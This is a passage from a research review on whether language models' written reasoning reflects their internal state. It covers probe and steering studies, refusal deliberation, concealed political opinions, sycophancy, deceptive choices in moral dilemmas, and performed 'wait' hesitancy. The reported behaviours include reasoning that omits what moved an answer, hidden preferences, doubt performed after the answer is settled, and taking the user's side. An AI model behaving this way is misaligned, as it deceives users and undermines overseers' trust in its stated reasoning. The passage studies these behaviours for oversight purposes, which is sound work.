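Another experiment tested whether the reasoning text reflects the evidence that moves the forecast. The researchers removed one article at a time, and in 460 of 1,303 cases the stated probability shifted by more than 0.05. In 107 of those 460 cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated runs of the same prompt. Some of these shifts may be chance, since each probability was an average over only three runs. The researchers also measured changes in the reasoning by shared words and characters, not meaning. When they planted a fabricated article instead, the model followed and cited it on 81% of questions, and followed it without mentioning it on 2.5%. So reasoning text sometimes leaves out what moved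 the model's confidence, but this was uncommon when the influence was a conspicuous new article.

### Refusals and apparent deliberation

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested whether four open-weight reasoning models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, use their chains of thought to weigh up requests that might be harmful. They labelled each final response as a refusal or not by a vote of four classifiers. A linear probe on the hidden state at the first reasoning token predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. A probe given only the first written word performed close to chance, so the signal doesn't come from that word. It may come partly from the request, whose wording can make a refusal predictable.

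The researchers then measured deliberation in two ways. For the first, they cut each chain at several points, sampled eight final responses from each cut, and recorded the share of refusals, $q$. They averaged the following quantity over chains:

$$\text{continuation variance} = 4q(1-q)$$

The score is 0 when all eight responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. If each verdict were a coin flip, the score would average 0.875. After 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2. A single dissenting response out of eight gives 0.44, so more than half of the cuts at that point must have produced eight identical verdicts. The score only compares responses from the same cut, so a chain that led to eight refusals at 20% and eight compliant answers at 80% would score 0 at both points.

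The second measure avoids that problem and comes closer to measuring hesitancy. Three language models labeled each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Ri and colleagues call a change between the two leanings an oscillation. They cut the reasoning off before and after each oscillation, sampled 100 final responses from each cut, and compared the refusal rates. If the difference was not statistically significant, they called the oscillation performative.

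Between 15% and 34% of chains, depending on the model, contained an oscillation. Of these oscillations, 71% to 92% were performative, meaning that the researchers detected no shift in the outcome, though a sample of 100 can miss small effects. About 74% of the oscillations occurred when at least 95% of the sampled responses already fell on the same side. This is direct evidence that the text can waver while the outcome stays the same. Some oscillations did have a significant effect, and 87% to 98% of those moved the outcome toward the new stance.

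Ri and colleagues also compared responses with reasoning on and off. The majority verdict stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. At the lower end, reasoning changed the verdict on 30% of prompts, which suggests that the decision is not always complete at the start.

One explanation is that an early reading detects a concern, and the refusal forms later. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a study of medical language models, found signs of a safety concern while the model was still reading the request in 11 of 14 cases that it went on to refuse, and in none of 20 harmless ones. A refusal stance was present at that stage in only 5 of the 14, but in all 14 once the model was writing. In six other cases the model showed signs of the same concerns and then complied, so an early concern does not always lead to refusal,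 though the numbers are small.

### Declined and concealed opinions

A model that gives a balanced answer to a political or moral question may have no clear preference, or it may have one and leave it out. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) compared open replies with forced choices on 220 contested questions, ranging from public policy and moral dilemmas to etiquette and software. They made six models pick a side, six times per question. Then, in a fresh conversation, a user who leaned one way or the other asked for help thinking the question through. Two language models scored how strongly each reply supported either side, up to 4 points.

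On public policy, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, two of the six models, reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet on 4%. Sonnet's balanced replies are therefore consistent with its weak preferences, but Muse's omit the strong preferences it showed in the forced choices.

Muse's policy replies gave almost no net support to the side it had picked (0.04 points on average), so "declined" would describe them as well as "conceals", the word Pradhan and colleagues use. Concealment is clearer when a model favors its own side without saying so. Across all models and topics, 46% of replies one-sidedly criticized the user's position when the user disagreed with the model's forced choice, compared with 16% when the user agreed. In 85% of the critical replies, the model never presented a view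 as its own.

A model can hedge even when its replies consistently favor one side. When a user who thought it was unacceptable to ask a friend about their rent asked for Sonnet's view, Sonnet called the matter "genuinely context-dependent" and offered a "tentative take". The judges scored that reply 2.0 points towards "acceptable", the answer Sonnet gave when forced to choose. They scored its reply to a user with the opposite view 1.5 points in the same direction. Outside researchers can't inspect Sonnet's hidden states, so they don't know how strongly its computation favored that side.

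Evidence from inside the models is available for the three open-weight models in the study. Ministral 14B follows the user's political leaning almost completely, yet a linear probe identified the side Ministral picks for itself with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. Steering against that side reversed the advice of Ministral and Qwen3.8-27B but barely affected Muse. Causal evidence is therefore missing for Muse, the model with the clearest gap between strong forced choices and neutral replies. All six models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so there was little or no deliberation to examine.

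The comparison also depends on what a forced choice measures. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between abstract values, with "equal preference" and "depends" as neutral options. The models chose a neutral option in 48% to 100% of cases. Forcing a choice may thus create a preference where the model has none, although answering "depends" could equally be a trained habit.

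Pressing the model in conversation has a different weakness, which is that the model may adopt the user's opinion. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, had simulated users question 13 assistants on 38 topics over five turns. Assistants that gave a balanced answer at first often took a position later, but it was often the user's. The median assistant sided with both a supporter and an opponent of the same claim on 50% of topics when the users asked for its opinion, and on 79% when the users argued their case. An opinion that appears only under pressure is therefore poor evidence that the model held it from the start. Some assistants were steadier. Kimi K2, for example, kept the same position with different users on about 60% of topics, even in debate.

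An assistant's decision to decline can depend on who asks. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six deployed systems and counted a balanced answer without a position as a refusal. On abortion, Google's Gemma refused everyone, whereas Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. All six systems readily sided with users on pineapple pizza. Uncertainty about abortion can't easily explain refusals that vary with the user's politics, so at least part of the reluctance is a policy about when to answer. Timoneda did not examine the models' hidden states.

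Inferring a concealed opinion from hidden states is also risky. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam studied Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote balanced text on all 84 test prompts. A probe trained on tweets by members of Congress placed nearly all of these prompts slightly on the Republican side. Tam traced about two thirds of that offset to a constant inherited from the tweets, and much of the rest to a feature for formal, list-like writing, which was more common in the Republican tweets. The probe had picked up style, and nothing in the text suggested a hidden Republican view. Pradhan and colleagues' probe is less exposed to this error because its labels come from the model's own choices. A test of performed hesitancy would need to score the hedges in a reply and measure the model's confidence in its own side at the same point, and none of these opinion studies did both.

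### Moral choices with reasoning

Moral dilemmas come closer to such a test, because researchers have compared models' immediate choices with those made after reasoning. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) had models choose between an honest and a deceptive option, such as whether to correct a manager who credits them with a colleague's work or accept the praise. When forced to answer at once, the models favored honesty about 80% of the time. Reasoning raised that share, and longer reasoning generally raised it more, so some of the immediate answers were not settled.

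The reasoning chains often read like balanced lists of pros and cons. Google's Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict Gemma 27B's decisions from chains that were cut off before revealing them. It was right for about 97% of the chains that ended in honesty but only 53% of those that ended in deception, where guessing would give 50%. Gemma gave its final choice a probability above 0.9 in all these cases. This suggests that the balance was performed, but Gemma may still have been undecided while it wrote the list, because the researchers measured the probability after the reasoning. Their sentence-by-sentence readings of a smaller Gemma model, on dilemmas where reasoning changed the answer, show it moving between the two options as it reasoned.

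Yuan and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps partly because generating more text, regardless of its content, moves models away from deceptive answers, which are less stable than honest ones. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) provides evidence that the content also matters. In two models that tended to act against their own moral judgment, thinking about what was at stake moved their choices back towards that judgment more than a non-moral task of the same length did.

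## Whether a readable answer is a settled answer

The second premise, that an answer researchers can read early is already settled, is the weakest part of the argument. A forced answer or a probe reading describes one moment in the chain. Whether the answer is settled depends on what happens afterwards and on what would have happened if the reasoning had gone differently.

### Four senses of "settled"

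Researchers call an answer "decided" or "committed" on the strength of four different findings, which run roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. The answer is *available*: the model gives it when forced to answer at once.
2. The answer is *decodable*: a probe can read it from the hidden states.
3. The answer is *stable*: further reasoning does not change it.
4. The answer is *causal*: it produces the final output, so changing it inside the model would change what the model eventually writes.

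An answer can be readable before it is settled. Suppose a student has to say whether 391 is prime. It looks prime, and she strongly suspects it is. If the teacher asked her now, she would say "prime", and a friend might guess that from her face. Then she divides 391 by 17, gets exactly 23, and changes her mind.

If she is given 397 next, she has the same hunch that the number is prime, but no division comes out even, so her answer never changes. A record of her forced answers would make it look settled from the start. But she would have dropped that answer if she had found a factor, so "wait, let me try 17" is as honest here as it was for 391. Her hunch causes her final answer only if she would write "prime" whatever the divisions showed.

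A stable answer can mean one that did not change or one that would not have changed. Counting switches in a finished chain of thought, as Datta and colleagues did, shows only whether the answer changed. Showing that hesitancy is performed requires evidence that the answer would not have changed, because a doubt is real if later reasoning could still overturn the answer, even if it never does.

### What a forced answer measures

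*Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) cuts a chain of thought every 30 tokens, forces five short answers at each cut, and records how often they match the final one:

$$c(t) = \Pr[\hat{a}_t = a_{\text{final}} \mid \text{question, first } t \text{ tokens of reasoning}]$$

If three of the five answers match, $c(t)$ is 0.6. Despite the word "commitment" in its title, the study describes this curve as an estimate of whether the answer is available.

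Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) state in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* that reading out a model's answer before its reasoning ends shows which answer is available, not when the model decided. They stopped Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models after fixed amounts of reasoning and made them choose an option. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-14B was right 50.4% of the time with no reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048, 76.6% after 8,192 and 76.8% with its full reasoning. The correct answer was available from the start on about half of the questions, but reasoning added a net 26 percentage points.

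Carlon and colleagues tested whether the rise came from the extra computation that more tokens allow, regardless of their content, by replacing the reasoning with an equally long piece of reasoning about another question. Accuracy fell by 18.1 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B and 17.8 for Qwen3-14B, so the forced answer depends on the content of the original reasoning. Shuffled or random tokens reduced accuracy less. If the models had simply ignored irrelevant text, all three replacements should have done about equal harm. Coherent reasoning about the wrong question seems to lead a model away from answers it would otherwise give.

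The probability behind a forced answer also depends on whether the model has finished reasoning. Carlon and colleagues compared GPT-OSS's completed chains at low and medium reasoning effort with high-effort chains cut at the same length. The cut chains were 14.5 to 26.3 points less accurate, but they gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in only 0.2% to 11.7% of cases, compared with 20.9% to 36.0% for the completed chains. Wrong answers forced from unfinished reasoning were therefore usually more tentative than wrong answers at the end, and reporting only the top letter hides this difference.

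Tracking wrong early answers tests stability more directly. When Qwen's early answer was wrong and the model had to answer immediately, it gave the correct answer in 20% to 30% of cases, which suggests that the reading itself depends on how the model is asked. After a long continuation, it gave the correct answer in 27% to 38% of cases. Between 36% and 56% of the continuations kept the original wrong answer, so many early mistakes were stable, but a large share were not.

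### Two probes at the same token

A probe avoids some problems of forced answering because it doesn't interrupt the chain of thought. But reasoning that weighs several candidates has to name them, and just before the model writes a name, its hidden state must contain whatever produces that name. In "perhaps it is Saturn", a probe at the word "is" may read "Saturn" because that is the next word, whether or not it will be the model's final answer.

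Han, Kim and Jeon separate these two signals in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of artificial puzzles in which several candidates play the same role and only a chain of rules picks out the right one. They asked two models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write out their reasoning, and kept the reasoning traces that ended in the correct answer. In each trace, they took the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, if the right one had not yet appeared. They then trained two probes of the same design on the hidden states at these tokens, one to predict the next candidate the model would mention and the other to predict its final answer.

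For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next mention was right 96.6% of the time and the probe for the final answer 22.1%. The baselines were 23.4% and 18.6%. The first baseline is higher because the next candidate is always a wrong one here, so a probe could improve on chance merely by learning to exclude the right one. Subtracting the baselines makes the settings easier to compare:

| Model and task | Next mention, above baseline | Final answer, above baseline |
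|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 73 points | 4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 62 points | 5 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B, public logic puzzles | 49 points | −1 point |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 23 points | 63 points |

On DecisionDepth, the final answer became readable to a probe only when the model was about to write it. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe's accuracy was at chance (18%) sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion. It rose to 39% four tokens before the mention and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after.

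A low score could also mean that the probe is too weak to detect an answer. To test this, Han and colleagues added the right candidate's representation to the hidden states at different strengths. The probe's accuracy was 97.5% at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth and 24.9% at a thirtieth, compared with 22.1% when nothing was added. The probe would therefore have detected a fairly faint answer, but only if the model stored it in the same format as the added representation.

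They also replaced the hidden state just before the model named one wrong candidate with the state from just before it named another in the same chain. The next name changed to match in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the inserted state came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no swap. The result was exploratory, and a state taken from just before a name is bound to help produce that name. Still, it suggests that the model can represent the candidate under discussion largely separately from its eventual choice.

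The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern. In that test, Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions in its reasoning mode, and the attention probe read the whole chain up to each point, as Boppana and colleagues' probe did. Both targets were readable, but the final answer was much more so. At points where the text had not yet mentioned any option letter, the final-answer probe was already 40 points above its baseline. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong letter 80% of the time and the correct letter 12%. A signal about the next word would not easily explain this result, which supports the earlier finding that answers to such questions can be decoded early.

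Han and colleagues can't say which difference reverses the result, because the model, task, positions and probe all changed together. They tried to test two models on both tasks with one method, but the probes for the next mention did not train properly on DecisionDepth. The choice of task may partly explain the reversal. Models can often answer MMLU questions from the question alone, but Llama's accuracy on DecisionDepth was at chance when it had to answer directly and 51% when it could write out its reasoning, so there may have been no early answer to read.

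In a smaller reasoning model, a probe could not read the final answer early, even on MMLU-type questions. A quarter of the way through the chains of a distilled R1 with 7 billion parameters, the probe predicted the final letter 29.4% of the time, against 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. It reached 91.5% only at the end. But this probe saw only the latest 64 tokens, and Boppana and colleagues' whole-chain probe averaged well above chance on a distilled R1 of the same size. The low early accuracy may therefore be due to the probe's short window rather than the model.

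### Tasks where the answer comes last

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, give the clearest example of an answer that does not exist until the reasoning is done. They trained probes on 12 tasks to predict the final answer from single hidden states. In one task, Parity, the model must say whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Models perform close to chance on it unless they use a chain of thought, in which they go through the sequence digit by digit.

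In Qwen3-32B, the probe gave the final answer a probability of 0.51 after the second-to-last digit and 0.94 after the last. In a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, which the researchers had trained on these tasks, the probability rose from 0.51 to 0.97. We would expect this jump if the models were really counting, because the last digit can always turn even into odd. The jump also shows that the probe can read the answer once it is present, so the flat line before it is not just a failure of the probe.

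On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the answer was partly readable from the first few tokens. But on almost all tasks, the best early reading was less accurate than the answer the model gave without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression rather than the result of planned reasoning. Alternatively, a probe that reads one token at a time may miss part of the signal, as it did in Boppana and colleagues' comparison of probes.

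Some of the early answers were reliable, and reasoning added almost nothing to accuracy on those questions. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the probe put nearly all its probability on one answer within the first five tokens. The model then skipped reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, 12.4% of MMLU and none of Parity. Across all tasks, it skipped reasoning on 2.8% of questions and lost 0.03 points of accuracy, a net loss of about one correct answer per hundred of those questions.

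Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tested whether reasoning matters while studying a different problem, the tendency of reinforcement learning to make chains of thought depart from ordinary language. They first needed to know that their models used the chains at all. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion weights and solved grade-school arithmetic problems. The researchers cut each chain into tenths and measured the probability of the final answer $y$ after each part:

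$$\pi(y \mid x, z_{0.0}),\ \pi(y \mid x, z_{0.1}),\ \dots,\ \pi(y \mid x, z)$$

where $x$ is the question and $z$ the full chain. If the answer were fixed at the start, these numbers would stay roughly level. In nearly all the trained models they rose towards the end, with one group of Gemma models as the exception. When Sullivan and Koller substituted a chain of similar length from another question, the probability of the original answer fell in every case, by 0.05 in one Gemma model and by 0.92 in one of the Qwen models.

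This is good evidence that not every chain is idle, but it is weaker evidence about large reasoning models. The average probability can rise even if the probability was high throughout on many questions. The models were also very small, wrote at most 256 tokens, and often computed the answer in their last line.

An answer can also be readable while the model is still consolidating it. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines models that reason in hidden states instead of words. The correct answer could sometimes be decoded at an intermediate step even though interfering with a later step could still change the outcome. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) gives more support for treating a readable answer as settled. It tracks how the model's own possible continuations divide among a fixed set of answers. In all its main conditions, the eventual answer, right or wrong,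 took a lasting lead before it appeared in the text. Because the study dates this lead by looking back from the end of the chain, it shows that the lead held, like the student's answer about 397, but doesn't establish that nothing could have changed it.

### Changing the answer from inside

If an early answer causes the final one, changing the early answer inside the model should change the final one. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, none of them reasoning models. The questions were yes-or-no: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports is plausible.

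Their probe reads the hidden state $h$ at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before any reasoning. It measures how closely $h$ points along the difference between the average states that precede the two answers:

$$s = \cos(h,\ \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}})$$

The probe predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 for most combinations of model and task. It did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped the models most.

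The researchers then used the same direction to steer the models away from answers they had gotten right. For comparison, they also steered along random directions of equal length, perpendicular to the probe direction. Steering along the probe direction changed more answers in every combination, and the difference was largest in the two largest models. Strong random steering also changed many answers, up to about half, because a model that can no longer reason guesses between the two options.

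The steered chains often defended the new answer. On one sports question, a model that had previously answered correctly wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. Cox and colleagues regard such invented premises as evidence that steering does more than break the model, since the false statement has to fit the conclusion. In a random sample of 200 chains with changed answers, however, a language model classified 47 as using false premises to support the answer and 40 as drawing an unsupported conclusion from true ones. It classified 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, so the reasoning in more than half of the sample was mostly incoherent.

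The experiment shares a weakness with the tool-call steering described earlier, because the researchers steered the model at every token, including those of the answer itself. Some of the changes may therefore come from biasing the last word rather than from altering an answer the model had already reached. The direction also may not represent "my answer is yes". When the researchers translated it into words, some of the top results were general concepts such as "impossible", which may lead the model to an answer without being one.

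The causal evidence is weaker still for reasoning models, the ones that write "wait" at length. In GPT-OSS 20B, early probes did well only on the anachronism task, and even there, steering changed hardly any more answers than random directions did. Li and colleagues report a larger effect from removing the answer token's direction from the hidden states. In a distilled R1 with 32 billion weights, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases on the planning test ProsQA. But the effect peaked in the late layers, where removing a token's direction also directly makes the model less likely to write that token.

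Information that is easy to read from a model can also be hard to control. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton used a probe to read accurately from the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter model whether an addition required carrying a 1 into a given column. He then tried to switch the carry on or off and checked whether only the corresponding digit changed. On 64 pairs of problems, one method produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for one version of the model and 12.5% for another, and a simpler replacement of hidden states never did. The failure may be due to where or how he intervened, but the probe's accuracy was not enough to show him how to control the answer.

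### Formed early and still open to revision

Another experiment by Cox and colleagues bears most directly on the difference between a readable answer and a settled one. They took 50 correct answers for each combination of model and task and changed the reasoning in two ways. In one version they deleted it, leaving only an ellipsis. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer without stating it. The averages over the five models are:

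| Task | Early probe (AUROC) | Answer changed when reasoning was deleted | Answer changed when reasoning was misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 7% | 68% |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 1% | 18% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.910 | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 6% | 32% |

Deleting the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. The models could usually reach the same answer without it, which supports the view that they had an answer early. But misleading reasoning often changed that answer. The contrast was greatest for anachronisms, where the probe was almost perfect and the models hardly needed to reason, yet they followed misleading reasoning two times out of three. On social questions the probe was just as accurate, but the answers changed far less often. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how easily misleading reasoning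 can change an answer.

The same contrast affects the interpretation of the swapped-reasoning tests. When Carlon and colleagues or Sullivan and Koller insert reasoning from another question, they remove useful text and also add text that may mislead the model. A large drop after such a swap shows that the model is sensitive to what it reads, but not that it had no answer beforehand.

The deletion figures also need some caution because they depend on the prompt. Qwen2.5-3B was 10.8 points less accurate on logical deduction when instructed to answer without reasoning, but it changed none of its 50 answers when an ellipsis replaced the reasoning. The worked examples in the ellipsis version still contained reasoning, which may have helped the model.

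A model that changes its answer in response to a planted error might not change it in ordinary use, because the model did not write the misleading argument and might never have produced one itself. An early answer can therefore be stable in practice and still be open to revision. If so, a "wait" that leads to a check may protect the answer from a mistake in the model's own reasoning. Whether a particular "wait" does this depends on what happens to the answer afterwards.

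## Doubt written after the answer has stopped changing

A "wait" is performed hesitancy only if the model writes it after its answer has settled and while its internal confidence is high. Checking this requires measuring where the answer settles and where the words of doubt appear in the same chain of thought. Scalena and colleagues measured both for three open-weight reasoning models, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B, using questions from MATH-500, the 2025 AIME, GPQA-Diamond and the ZebraLogic logic puzzles.

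### The sentence at which the answer settles

The commitment boundary $i^*$ is the sentence that brings the largest rise in $p_i$, the probability of the model's top next token when the researchers force an answer after $i$ of the chain's $n$ sentences:

$$i^* = \underset{1 \le i \le n}{\arg\max}\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In the quiz about the shortest day, the three sentences produced rises of 0.05, 0.42 and 0.03. The second sentence was therefore the boundary, and "Wait, perhaps it is Saturn" came after it.

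The formula picks the largest rise in confidence, so it would return a boundary even for a chain in which confidence grew gradually. The size of that rise relative to the others is better evidence of a sudden change. In the median GPT-OSS 20B chain, the largest rise was 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues also report that $p_i$ stayed above the midpoint between its first and last values after the boundary. That midpoint can be low (0.50 in the example), but in the MATH-500 chains of GPT-OSS 20B that they examined, most readings were close to either the starting level or the final one.

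In Gemma 4, the boundary often came after only 13% to 23% of the chain's tokens, while in GPT-OSS 20B it came after 43% to 68%. In many of GPT-OSS 20B's MATH-500 chains, the model would have given a different answer with high confidence at some point before the boundary. Those chains were more than twice as long as the ones that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens versus 306).

### Hedging before and after the boundary

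To locate the doubt, Scalena and colleagues counted sentences with a word such as "wait", "but", "check" or "let's" among their first three words, separately before and after the boundary, on MATH-500, AIME and GPQA. The shares of such sentences were similar in both parts. "Wait" and "but" were among the most common markers in both, and no marker became consistently rarer or more common after the boundary in all three models.

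The third premise, that the text shows doubt while the answer is settled, therefore holds for many of these chains if forced answering is a fair test of "settled". A reader can also infer almost nothing from a single "wait" about whether the answer can still change. If the boundary lies 20% of the way through a chain and "wait" is equally frequent throughout, four out of five instances come after it. The count overstates doubt, though, because "but" and "let's" often just introduce the next step of a calculation.

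Scalena and colleagues then tested whether the text after the boundary affects the answer. In GPT-OSS 20B's AIME chains, they changed some of the numbers by 1 to 5 and forced the model to answer again. In one version, they cut the chain off at the boundary and changed numbers in the remaining text. In the other, they kept the whole chain and changed only numbers after the boundary. With 20% of the numbers changed, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and 95% when they came after it. With 50% changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

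Heavy corruption of the later text still changed 28% of answers, which is too many to call that text inert. The comparison is also biased toward finding that the later text matters little, because the model could still read an intact solution above it when the researchers corrupted it, whereas nothing intact followed the early text when they corrupted that. But some of the 28% may have nothing to do with checking. The later text often restates the answer, so if "the answer is 113" becomes "the answer is 116", the model may just copy the wrong number.

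Removing the later text had no such effect. When the researchers cut these chains at the boundary and changed nothing else, the model gave its original answer every time. Cox and colleagues found the same contrast in non-reasoning models, which often kept an answer when the reasoning was removed but dropped it when the reasoning was made misleading.

Scalena and colleagues excluded chains for questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and chains in which reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. This removes the easy recall questions on which other researchers found the earliest answers, as well as most chains that end in a mistake, so we can't infer from the boundary results how common performed hesitancy is in ordinary use.

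The researchers acknowledge that the words they add to force an answer push the model towards one it might otherwise have kept weighing. They also warn against treating the later text as useless, since it might adjust the model's confidence or help with a follow-up question, and their test measures neither effect.

### Fewer reconsiderations in confident chains

Boppana and colleagues reached a more favorable view of written doubt. They had a language model label the steps of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU chains as reconsiderations, realizations, backtracks or none of these. They then compared the 215 chains in which the probe's confidence never fell below 90% with the other 307:

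| Labeled moments per step | Always-confident chains | Other chains |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realization | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| All three | 0.020 | 0.045 |

So a chain of 100 steps would contain two such moments if the model was confident throughout, and four or five otherwise. This is evidence against the fourth premise, that written doubt does not track internal confidence. But it is much weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract, which says these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. If the two groups of chains were equally long, about 24% of the labeled moments would come from always-confident chains. That share would be smaller if the less confident chains were longer, but the rate per step would still differ by only a factor of about two.

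The comparison group is also broader than the abstract suggests. It includes chains that start at 85% and climb steadily to 95%, even though they contain no large shift. The reconsiderations in the always-confident chains are some of the clearest candidates for performed hesitancy, because the probe's confidence in one answer was high from the first step.

Boppana and colleagues also checked whether labeled moments within a chain followed shifts in the probe's answer. They looked for 20% changes in the probability of the probe's top answer from one step to the next, then for a labeled moment within the next ten steps. In R1's MMLU chains, reconsiderations were twice as common after such a shift as elsewhere, but the researchers found no such pattern on GPQA. In GPT-OSS, the labeled moments tended to come before the shift instead. The trends also changed substantially with the length of the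 window and the size of the shift, so the researchers concluded that there was no consistent local relationship.

These findings are compatible with Scalena and colleagues' because they rest on different comparisons. Boppana and colleagues compared whole chains, mostly from different questions, while Scalena and colleagues compared positions within a chain. Suppose a model writes "wait" twice in 100 steps on a question it finds easy and four times in 100 steps on one it finds hard, spreading the word evenly through both chains. A reader can use the number of "waits" to help guess which question left the model less confident, but can't tell from any single "wait" whether the answer has settled.

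In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in one model, a distilled R1 with 32 billion weights. At the start of a new paragraph, the model gave "Wait" an average probability of 26% in chains that ended in a wrong answer and 15% in chains that ended in a right one, so the word's probability carries some information about the whole chain. Within correct chains, however, "Wait" appeared both before and after the probability of the correct answer jumped. After the jump, it typically introduced phrases such as "let me double-check". These results support the explanation but don't settle it, because a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean the model had low confidence.

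### Whether re-checking changes the answer

When a model writes "let me double-check", it may actually check something and may catch a mistake. Kang, Deng and colleagues looked for such corrections in *First Try Matters* (2025), using 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find every sentence that produced a candidate answer, then compared each candidate with the next one in the chain.

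More than 90% of the stretches of text between one candidate answer and the next left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. Usually, less than 2% of them changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of all tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 90% figure is weak evidence of whether the doubt was honest, because even the most careful check can only confirm a first answer that is right, as with the student who finds no factor of 397. The share of wrong answers that the later text repairs is more informative. If 80% of first answers were right, a gain of 1.4 to 3.5 points would mean a net repair of 7% to 18% of the wrong ones. That is a small improvement for so much text, but more than a purely decorative check would achieve.

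Kang and colleagues also selected chains that repeated the correct answer more than six times, ended the reasoning at one of those repetitions, and let the model write its response. The answer changed in less than 0.5% of cases. These chains were unusually stable, but their later re-checks were clearly unnecessary for the answer.

Checks of intermediate results find errors somewhat more often. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 classify the reflective steps that four reasoning models wrote on mathematics problems. They separated a "rethink", which changes the strategy, from a "recheck", which verifies something already derived. About 5% to 15% of rechecks found an error, and the rest only confirmed the earlier result. Some of these corrections would not appear in Kang and colleagues' count, because the model may fix a calculation before it has proposed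 any answer.

Both groups found more reflection on easier problems. In Long and colleagues' data, all four models had their highest share of reflective steps on MATH-500, which is easier than AIME. This seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues' finding that confident chains contain fewer reconsiderations. Part of the explanation may be that models spend more of the chain finding a first answer on hard problems, which leaves a smaller share for re-checking. Boppana and colleagues also compared chains from a single exam, which avoids differences between problem sets. Frequent re-checking does not reliably indicate that a problem is difficult.

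Re-checks that change a final answer don't always improve it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that checks after an initial answer corrected only five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, and all five corrections concerned formatting. The checks by QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, corrected none of its wrong answers and made three right ones wrong.

### How much a single step contributes

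Comparing answers before and after a check shows whether the answer changed, but not whether the model used the check. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to measure this for every step. They slightly altered the numbers in one step, forced an answer directly after it, and recorded the change in the probability of the model's original final answer. They did this once with the preceding steps intact ($\Delta_{\text{intact}}$) and once with the numbers in those steps altered too ($\Delta_{\text{altered}}$), then averaged the sizes of the two changes:

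$$\text{True-Thinking Score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\big)$$

If altering a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94 in the intact chain and from 0.40 to 0.25 in the altered one, the score is 0.08, the average of the two drops. The second drop matters because a step may be redundant when the earlier text is correct but still able to correct the answer when that text is wrong, which is the purpose of a self-check.

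Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH problems, about 35% of steps were decorative in Kimi-K2.6, a very large open-weight model, and nearly 60% were in Qwen3.6-35B. Most of these were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In some cases, the model gave the wrong answer after the researchers corrupted its earlier reasoning, even though they left a correct self-check in place. When they added a direction to the hidden states of the check, the model recovered the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases, so the check contained information the model needed but had made little use of.

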